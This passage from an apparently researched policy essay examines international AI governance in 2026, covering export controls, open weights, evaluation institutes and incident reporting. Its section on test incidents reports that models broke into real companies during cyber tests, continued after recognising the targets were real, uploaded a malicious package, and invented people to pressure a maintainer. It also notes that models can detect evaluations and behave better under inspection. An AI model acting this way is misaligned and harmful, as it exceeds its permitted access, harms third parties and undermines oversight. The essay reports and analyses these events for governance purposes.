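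Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they export any listed technology, stating who will receive it, where and for what use. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained permission for open-source release within a week, according to a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The system could become stricter without a new law. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI.

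### How long does a lead last?

Controls on closed models limit access to their capabilities only until somebody publishes an equivalent model. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from general benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), found a longer lag in October for cyber security.

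A body that wants to act before people can download a model with a dangerous skill has roughly three to seven months after a closed model with that skill first goes on sale, or longer if it tests models before release. On Epoch AI's figure, an open-weight model could by mid-2027 match the models that defeated AISI's Zero Energy network, although AISI has warned against predicting cyber skills from the average gap between closed and open-weight models.

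Territorial governments can act within that window. BIS's November chip rule took effect almost immediately, and China allowed 30 days for comments on its draft. The ITU revises its treaty too rarely to act that quickly.

Raschka put the best American open-weight model about six months behind the frontier. If every Chinese company stopped publishing weights, the gap between open-weight models and the frontier would therefore widen from about three months to six. An agreement that bound only American companies would not widen it, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. Because one publisher can supply the whole world, open release is a best-shot good for those who want the technology, and withholding a capability is a weakest-link good for those who want to restrict it.

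The window is most useful for preparation. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos 5 to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. But a hospital that takes a year to update its software gains little from a six-month head start.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Since 1996, the Wassenaar Arrangement has coordinated export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Its 42 member states run it from a small secretariat in Vienna. It counts as task-specific because its subject is narrow and its members, who include Russia, Ukraine, India and the United States, cut across alliances.

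Members agree on common lists of what to control, then write the lists into their own laws and decide on each licence themselves. They tell one another about certain licences they refuse, but another member may still approve the sale. The system resembles ICAO's, except that members are not audited.

The Wassenaar Arrangement makes all decisions by consensus, so any single government can block a change, unlike in ICAO's Council. This became a serious problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and chip-making equipment, which it had worked out with like-minded governments, and waived licence requirements for countries that adopted equivalent rules. Such a coalition can act faster than the Arrangement, but it gives up the broad membership that made the Arrangement valuable.

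The Arrangement's attempt to control hacking tools is the closest precedent for AI. In December 2013 its members added systems that create or deliver "intrusion software" to its control list, after companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. When BIS proposed American rules in 2015, security researchers protested that they would need licences to report flaws to colleagues abroad. The members agreed on exemptions for such reports in 2017, and the American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. That delay is many times longer than the present lead of closed models over open ones.

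The delay was justified because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, and a hasty rule would have hurt the defenders. The same problem arose with Fable 5, when Anthropic described the behaviour that alarmed the government as routine defensive work.

Adding model weights to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists would do little about open release. The Arrangement exempts technology in the public domain, as do American and Chinese export rules. China, whose companies publish the strongest open models, is also not a member, just as it is not a member of the Mekong River Commission despite being the river's most important upstream state.

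### Should developers publish weights at all?

Supporters of open release want more people to benefit from the technology. Researchers can examine an open model directly, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to a foreign company. Open models also put pressure on prices. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency with a stake in the subject, reports that Kimi K3 costs a third as much to access as Fable 5 and that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of recent downloads on Hugging Face.

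The June directive gave supporters of open weights a better argument. Europeans lost Fable 5 overnight because a foreign government could order its developer to switch it off, which nobody can do to a model on a customer's own computers. Open weights therefore give countries without a frontier developer some protection against the decisions of countries that have one.

Critics reply that the same independence protects criminals. Fable 5's main defence is a set of separate filters that Anthropic runs on its own servers. Someone with the weights could run the model without the filters and train away its own refusals. The developer could not see the misuse, close the account or fix the flaw. A company that publishes weights gains customers and reputation, while other people bear much of the harm.

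Supporters of open weights can fairly answer that closed models leak too, and Anthropic itself thinks no model can resist every attempt to bypass its safeguards. The case for restricting an open model therefore depends on how much it adds to the tools attackers already have. A model weaker than several on the market adds little, but one that leads in finding vulnerabilities could add a great deal until people have repaired the flaws it finds. This favours delaying the release of a few models over banning open weights in general.

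### What could an agreement cover?

A delay works only if every country with a developer near the frontier observes it, which today means at least the United States and China. They could agree on which abilities warrant a delay and how long it should last, and each could enforce it on its own companies. China's registration system already gives officials a chance to do so before publication. The United States has no equivalent for open-weight models, and a mandatory delay there would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

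Cutting off foreign users needs a different kind of rule, because one government can do it alone and the harm falls on other countries. Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law. An international agreement could give foreign users similar protection by requiring notice, reasons and a period in which hospitals and other essential services keep their access. Few governments would accept such limits in an emergency, but they might agree to explain a cut-off afterwards.

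A body can also attract members by offering them technology. China promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025, when they share technology or help one another build skills. This gives poorer countries a reason to join that the Wassenaar Arrangement, which restricts technology exports, cannot offer. But it also makes their access depend on the goodwill of one supplier, the same weakness that Europeans discovered in June.

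## Which design suits evaluations and incident reports?

Evaluations seem to be the part of AI oversight that countries could share most easily. Governments can share test results without sharing chips or weights, and a warning is still useful to others after one government acts on it. Tests also take far more work to prepare than to repeat. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run then cost $168, according to Constantin, so a dozen runs come to about $2,000. If ten countries each built such a network, they would spend fifty months of work in total to learn roughly what one of them could tell the rest after five. Specialists are also scarce and institutes compete for them, as the moves from the EU AI Office to AISI suggest.

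A second tester is still worth paying for. Irregular, a private company that builds and runs cyber tests, also examined GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39 per cent on hard challenges, against 17 per cent for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. Both testers found a large improvement, but someone who had seen only the Zero Energy results would have underrated the older model and might have overrated the newer one.

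Two competent governments could also disagree about the same model by chance, without either having made a mistake. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier and weaker simulated network, succeeding in 3 of AISI's 10 attempts. If the true success rate is 30 per cent, another institute that repeats the ten attempts has about a 15 per cent chance of seeing at most one success, and the same chance of seeing five or more.

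### Secrets, consent and stale tests

To find out whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, testers have to know which steps are difficult, and governments keep that knowledge secret. A set of good questions, with the model's correct answers marked, would help a weapons programme, so no state would give it to a body that included its rivals. Cyber tests on invented companies are easier to share. AISI, for example, published a technical report on Zero Energy.

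Companies also have secrets. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check how it reached them. An international tester with staff from competing countries would probably meet more resistance.

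Most testers, like AISI, also depend on the developer's consent. Anthropic's terms for METR have changed within months. For a review in October, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and gave up any veto over their published risk analysis. Another company could offer less, and Anthropic could reverse these terms. The EU AI Office is unusual among the authorities that test frontier models because it can demand access.

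Several rival developers can still give access voluntarily at the same time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. All four are American, so the pilot does not show that a Chinese developer would give the same evaluators access.

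Tests go out of date quickly. AISI measures cyber ability by the length of task, in a human expert's time, that a model can complete reliably. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier its estimate had been 8 months. At the faster pace, this length doubles in about the time AISI took to build Zero Energy. Models defeated the network much sooner than AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected. An international body that had to negotiate each new test among its members would fall further behind.

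Another difficulty, as Rost notes, is that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and full access to the weights does not solve the problem. A model may therefore behave better during an inspection than when customers use it.

### The network of institutes

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", as the American institute's name had already done. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, but not China.

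The members have run joint tests to see whether they get the same answers. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Seemingly minor differences in set-up changed the results. Later exercises covered ten languages and then AI agents. In the language tests, safeguards tended to work slightly less well outside English, and people still needed to check the automated graders.

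Perhaps because of those findings, the network has since focused on testing methods. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document that uses the network's initials, covers how to define a test's purpose and choose a test. Members need to agree on such methods before they can use each other's results, but the document doesn't commit any member to rely on another's results.

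The network also has to accommodate members' national aims. CAISI, the American institute, hosted the San Diego meeting and says its draft guidance anticipated much of the consensus there. In a statement from its parent agency, NIST (2026), it promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Such advocacy is normal for a government office, and it gives other members a reason to keep their own testers.

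### Who could act on the results?

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, against 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The models faced no defenders, and a set-up error gave them a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained. The error weakens the result, though it hardly explains why GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

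AISI had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra and tested it between 10 and 13 November, according to Constantin, before OpenAI launched the model later that month. AISI published its results on 1 December. They supported OpenAI's own rating of "Critical", which the company gives to a model that can, for example, attack hardened targets from start to finish given only a broad goal. The rating is part of OpenAI's policy, so OpenAI decides what follows from it.

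Britain warned its own organisations. The US government could have cut off foreign users, as it did with Fable 5 in June, and the EU AI Office could have demanded documents or tested the model itself. But the institute with the evidence had no power over the product, and the US and EU authorities had to decide for themselves how far to trust that evidence.

METR's October review is a similar example from a private tester. In its August risk report, which covered its models up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's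 safeguards or training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR agreed that the July models posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

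Only Anthropic had to consider either review. California's attorney general can enforce a developer's published safety framework, but a reviewer's doubts about a risk estimate are not by themselves a breach. A non-profit can also come under pressure from the government it might hope would act. For example, the FTC's investigation of the summer's incidents also covers METR.

Reviews like these also cover only part of a company's conduct. The same risk report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of chats at 133 million. Someone testing the public model would have found the filters working. Finding such a gap takes an inspector who can examine how the company runs its systems, which is closer to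 licensing than to testing.

### Tests that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, the testing itself caused spillovers. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had reached Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations. Claude was doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into an imaginary company's network and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

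- Opus 4.7 could not reach its imaginary target and attacked a real company with the same name. In four separate runs it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised each time that the system was real and continued.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to go further.
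- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious.

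CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported one at Google (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

AISI, a government tester, did no better. It ran 122 attempts at a cyber challenge with seven models, and gave them internet access because a human attacker would have it. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no lasting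 harm, though it admitted that in several cases this was due to human vigilance.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the rate for Mythos 5 as nine runs in 43. The nine runs did not all go wrong independently, because one agent left messages on GitHub that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution.

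These episodes suggest that tests can create risks as well as information. A laboratory that asks a capable model to break into systems needs containment, just as one that studies dangerous viruses does. AISI has since stopped routinely giving models open internet access. A shared tester would run the most dangerous versions of many companies' models in one place, with their filters off, exposing its host country and everyone connected to the internet to the risk of an escape.

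### Who had to be told?

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified the three incidents the next day. On 27 July it told its testing partner and began contacting the three organisations, and on 30 July it published its account. The account lists PyPI among those Anthropic told, but no regulator. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by publication had noticed anything.

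California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The term roughly covers death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic reported no injuries and no attempt at concealment, so its incidents probably fell outside the definition.

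The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Stolen credentials and a few hundred rows of data might not qualify. The stricter Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed, sets a five-day deadline for a first report of a serious cyber security breach. The Act's research exemption makes it doubtful that the code covers test runs, but if it does, the deadline would have been 29 July.

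| Party | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a model on the market | Must report serious incidents | Must report critical safety incidents |
| Developer of a model used only in the laboratory | Probably no duty | Same duty as for a released model |
| Private testing company | No duty | No duty |
| Government tester abroad | No duty | No duty |
| Company that the model broke into | No duty, though data-protection law may require a report | No duty, though other breach laws may apply |

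The gaps in reporting requirements therefore mostly concern testers and victims. AISI told GitHub and other affected parties, then published its report a week after the discovery, but EU and California AI laws did not require it to do either. Data-protection law generally requires the company that lost the data to report the breach, which does not help when that company has not noticed it.

No international authority has a duty to collect such reports either. The OECD keeps a log based on news coverage, and the summary in its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is AI-generated. The entry dates the break-ins from April to July and omits the one in January, which Anthropic disclosed only after the entry appeared.

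Developers also investigate themselves. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress much the same and later retreated from it. By September Anthropic had judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The company deserves credit for revising its view in public, but in aviation the first account of a crash is not left to the manufacturer.

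### Mutual recognition or one tester?

Under mutual recognition, each country would keep its own institute and accept the others' results. A government could keep weapons secrets within its own country and still run its own test if it doubted a result. Britain and Germany have already agreed to cooperate on managing the risks of advanced AI, in AISI's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security*. Recognition would go further, since Germany would treat a British result as its own. Ten members could need up to 45 bilateral agreements, or a single text that all ten accept.

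A national institute might trust its own country's companies too much, as the FAA did with Boeing over the 737 MAX. That danger would be smaller if the institute had to state which tests the developer ran itself, how many attempts it made, which filters were off and which exact version it examined. A result should also expire after a few months, or when the developer changes the model, because abilities grow quickly. Countries without an institute would still depend on the countries that have one.

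One international tester would treat those countries more equally and would need to negotiate access with each developer only once. But a mistake there could affect the results for every developer's models in the same way, with no independent result to compare. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same partner, Irregular, with an internet connection that should not have been there. The secrets problem would also be worse because staff from rival states would work in one building.

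Members could get much of the saving without merging their institutes. Most of the cost is in building a test, so one institute could build a simulated network and lend it to the others, each of which would run it on the developers that cooperate with it. Sharing is risky because a developer that obtains a copy can train its models on it. Any institute can test open-weight models without the developer's consent, which makes them good subjects for joint exercises. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so members could examine at least part of China's work without its participation.

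Incident reports suit a single body better than tests do, because a warning is more useful the more organisations it reaches, and a report can leave out most trade secrets. Anthropic searched its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found its own break-ins within another day. The January case went unnoticed until August. If somebody had caught it at once and warned others, Irregular could have closed the connection before Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 went through it.

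## Can these tasks be kept apart in an international system?

One worldwide body could collect incident reports while national institutes continue to test models. That division works only if the tasks can be separated. A simple check is to ask how the failure of one task would affect the others.

| If this fails | Compute tracking | Weight security | Evaluation | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
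| **Compute tracking:** a company hides a large training run | – | Nobody checks how the company guards the new weights | Testers do not know the model exists | Nobody expects reports from this developer |
| **Weight security:** someone steals or publishes a copy | The new holder has the model without a training run that officials could detect | – | The new holder can remove the safeguards that testers examined | Whoever runs the copy will not report what it does |
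| **Evaluation:** testers miss a dangerous skill | Officials set the reporting threshold too high | The developer guards the weights too lightly, or publishes them | – | The first warning comes from an attack |
| **Incident reporting:** a developer conceals a failure | Officials do not learn how someone evaded them | Other holders remain open to the same kind of theft | Testers repeat the mistake that caused it | – |

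Herbert Simon's standard requires only that the links between parts be weaker than the links within them, so tasks can be kept apart even though each affects all the others. Most links between these tasks only require one body to give another information, without negotiation. For example, a compute registry could send testers a monthly list of the companies with enough chips for a large training run. Since such runs take months, the list would usually arrive in time.

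Evaluation and weight security are harder to separate because test results affect how the weights should be protected. If testers find that a model can break into hardened networks, the developer should guard the weights more strictly and perhaps not publish them. That costs the developer money, so it will dispute the result. A body responsible only for testing would bear none of the losses from a delay, while one that promotes open models would not have to deal with the harm from an attack. The US Federal Communications Commission and Federal Aviation Administration clashed over 5G and aircraft altimeters for much the same reason.

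Belfield keeps these decisions together in his plan for domestic regulation. A company would notify its government before a frontier training run, show how it protects the weights, report on its use of large data centres, and submit the model to tests before release. For the weights, he refers to five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. When he wrote in 2024, no company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs. The two highest levels are meant to withstand attacks by states. A regulator needs to know what the model can do to choose sensibly among the levels.

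Splitting such a sequence of tasks between organisations makes it more likely to fail, as some invented figures show. To keep a dangerous model from criminals, officials have to notice the training run, testers have to recognise the skill, and the developer has to protect the weights. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed 0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent of the time. If three separate bodies handle the steps, and each of the two handovers between them also works 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent. Overlap within a task makes success more likely. A second tester, as good as the first and independent of it, raises the success rate of the testing step from 90 to 99 per cent, so all three steps succeed 80 per cent of the time if no handover fails.

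### A dangerous result for a public model

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a new model. Three weeks later, a government institute in another country finds that the model can break into well-defended networks.

Once a model's weights are public, a body for weight security could do very little. It could ask Hugging Face and other hosts to remove the weights, which would slow down newcomers, but existing copies would remain, as Meta found with LLaMA. It could also press the company to hold back the next version.

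A compute registry would rarely detect the attackers, because it would track clusters of thousands of chips and a model the size of Kimi K3 needs only about 35 to load. Governments could order cloud companies to run the model only for customers they have identified. That would stop careless criminals, but not anyone with a few dozen chips of their own.

The institute has to decide whom to tell. If it publishes at once, attackers will learn which file to download, but defenders have no reason to hurry until they are warned. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish after an agreed period, often 90 days. Here the maker cannot repair copies on other people's computers, so the delay is useful only if defenders use it to strengthen their own networks. The institute would need to agree on a publication date with whichever body can reach those defenders, and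 neither would need the chip registry for this.

Even a well-timed warning depends on territorial governments to act on it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN special envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). An international body could send every country the same warning, but many would have almost nobody to respond.

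On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which bears on such a case. They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They also committed to early warning systems. But the declaration does not name anyone to decide which findings are sensitive, which is the most difficult question in the example. The developers who signed also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", which means editing a model so that it stops refusing requests, but did not promise any particular remedy.

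If the institute had found the same skill three weeks before publication, the developer's home government could have asked for a delay, and defenders could have been warned before attackers had the model. The tasks are hardest to separate before release, when a joint decision can still prevent harm. They are easy to separate afterwards, mainly because several of the bodies have nothing left to decide. An international testing body would therefore gain more from a quick way to reach the developer's home government than from close ties with other international bodies.

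### Which tasks do the proposals bundle?

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis et al., 2024) gives four reasons for international rules: harm that crosses borders, companies that move to escape regulation, countries with unequal capacity, and the need for compatible rules. The paper applies these to nine policy areas and finds a strong case for overseeing providers of computing power, evaluating models and monitoring incidents internationally. The case for controlling the distribution of chips is weaker or mixed. Because the paper scores each area separately, it cannot show which areas have to be governed together.

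Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, propose four models:

- A commission of experts would establish what is known about the opportunities and risks, a job the UN's scientific panel has partly taken on.
- A governance organisation would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A partnership of governments and companies would develop advanced AI and spread access to it.
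- A joint project would give safety researchers more resources and access to models.

These models divide the work by function (knowledge, rules, access and research) instead of by object, such as chips or weights. The governance organisation could handle compute tracking, weight security and evaluation, which would avoid handovers between those tasks but also leave it with most of the difficult politics.

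*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) suggests leaving the tasks with states. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions, and national regulators would oversee companies. A state would pass if its rules and enforcement met international standards. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and refuse to sell those jurisdictions inputs such as chips. The plan resembles ICAO's audits combined with the American and European restrictions on airlines.

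Under certification, the links between tasks matter less internationally, because each government manages them domestically. But a good average across a country's regulators can hide a bad one, and even a regulator with an excellent reputation can fail, as the FAA did when it certified the 737 MAX. Trade limits would also be harder to apply than a ban on landing, because customs officers can identify an aircraft but can't tell from looking at a shirt whether it was designed with an uncertified model.

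Belfield also wants domestic regulation in each country, alongside three international institutions. An International AI Agency would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would spread the benefits of the technology and check safeguards. The Secure Chips Agreement's condition on chip imports would give governments a reason to heed the agency's findings. The United States and its allies would also train frontier models together in a partnership with companies. This partnership would put chips, weights and tests in the same secure facilities. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

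The whole plan is enforced through access to chips, so it depends on training compute continuing to drive progress. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if training methods improved sharply or developers learned to spread a training run across many sites.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests how rivals might see such a plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Several discuss the American Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled nuclear raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. By the same account, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable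 to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. China could reasonably see a chip agreement run by America's allies as another attempt to make American dominance permanent.

Other critics object that a club of advanced states would deepen global inequality, a complaint many countries also make about the nuclear treaty. The comparison is limited because nuclear weapons are one class of weapon, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI is still instructive.

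In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) foresee a "regime complex", a set of institutions that deal with overlapping parts of a problem, with none in charge. On this view, the practical question is how to make the institutions work together.

| Proposal | Which tasks go together? | Who belongs? | What gives it force? |
|---|---|---|---|
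| Ho and colleagues | Standards and perhaps monitoring, with advice, access and research elsewhere | States, with companies and researchers in some bodies | Mainly members' own laws |
| Trager and colleagues | All of them, within each state, under one certificate | States that want to trade freely | Limits on imports and exports |
| Belfield | Inspection and testing in one agency, chips in a linked agreement | Allies first, rivals last | Access to advanced chips |
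| Klein and Patrick | No fixed bundle | Different states in different institutions | Whatever each institution already has |

### What governments signed up to in 2026

Norway and Finland led the broadest attempt to create a new institution. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office, asks companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026) counted the European Commission and leaders and ministers of 21 countries as supporters in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. By 20 November, 32 states had signed.

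Stanciuc describes the institution's job as verifying compliance, but the call's wording is weaker. An institution that enables verification could supply tools and methods while each state checks its own companies. The call also has no provisions on chips or on securing weights, the two subjects on which the supplier states would resist most.

France, Japan and the UK did sign the Paris Declaration seven weeks later. It commits them to common evaluation methods and better sharing of information about incidents, but on a cooperation mechanism it commits them only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This fits the idea that states more readily join agreements that require less of them. But prestige may explain the signatures just as well. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting, and Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped to broker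 a global agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

Neither the United States nor China was among the nine governments in Paris, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain market access (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). That condition would provide some of the enforcement that Trager and colleagues seek through trade. France could hardly impose it alone, because EU law governs which models companies may sell there.

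António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked states at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and help for countries that lack expertise. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that makers of AI should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

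Before the summit, Gill described the proposal more modestly, as something countries could use to build their own safety systems rather than a treaty or regulation. The summit's discussions left out military uses of AI, just as the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the proposal.

None of the institutional proposals directly solves a problem that the summit raised for small states. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to have a "kill switch" that cuts off a foreign model in an emergency, and she thinks a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country. Barbados could write both rules into its own law without an international body. But it is a small market, and a developer that dislikes the terms could stop selling there. An international organisation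 could help by drafting a standard sales clause that many small states adopt together, although the clause would not cover models that people download for free.

Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so that poorer countries would have some computing power. Access to a pool could give countries a reason to join a body that also inspects, as the IAEA's promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology does. A shared pool would also be easy to monitor, since its owners would know every chip in it.

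### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, have so far chosen to talk to each other directly. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The US treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

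Incident reporting was thus one of the rivals' first practical arrangements, which fits its position in the table of dependencies. A warning can leave out how a model works, whereas joint testing would reveal far more. Hatz describes a study that found the same difficulty in nuclear safety cooperation, where more complex safety technology required more trust between the two sides because explaining it risked exposing secrets. The value of an announced reporting channel will still depend on what each government sends through it.

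A bilateral channel has only one pair of parties, so it avoids nearly all the bargaining that Scharpf's law predicts. But it also leaves out everyone else, so Barbados, for example, would learn nothing from Washington and Beijing's warnings unless they passed them on.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more demanding arrangement, in which AI laboratories would agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity.

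Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, and testers use the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*). If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/3) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and gives one number that testers can compare across models if they use the same text and divide it into words in the same way.

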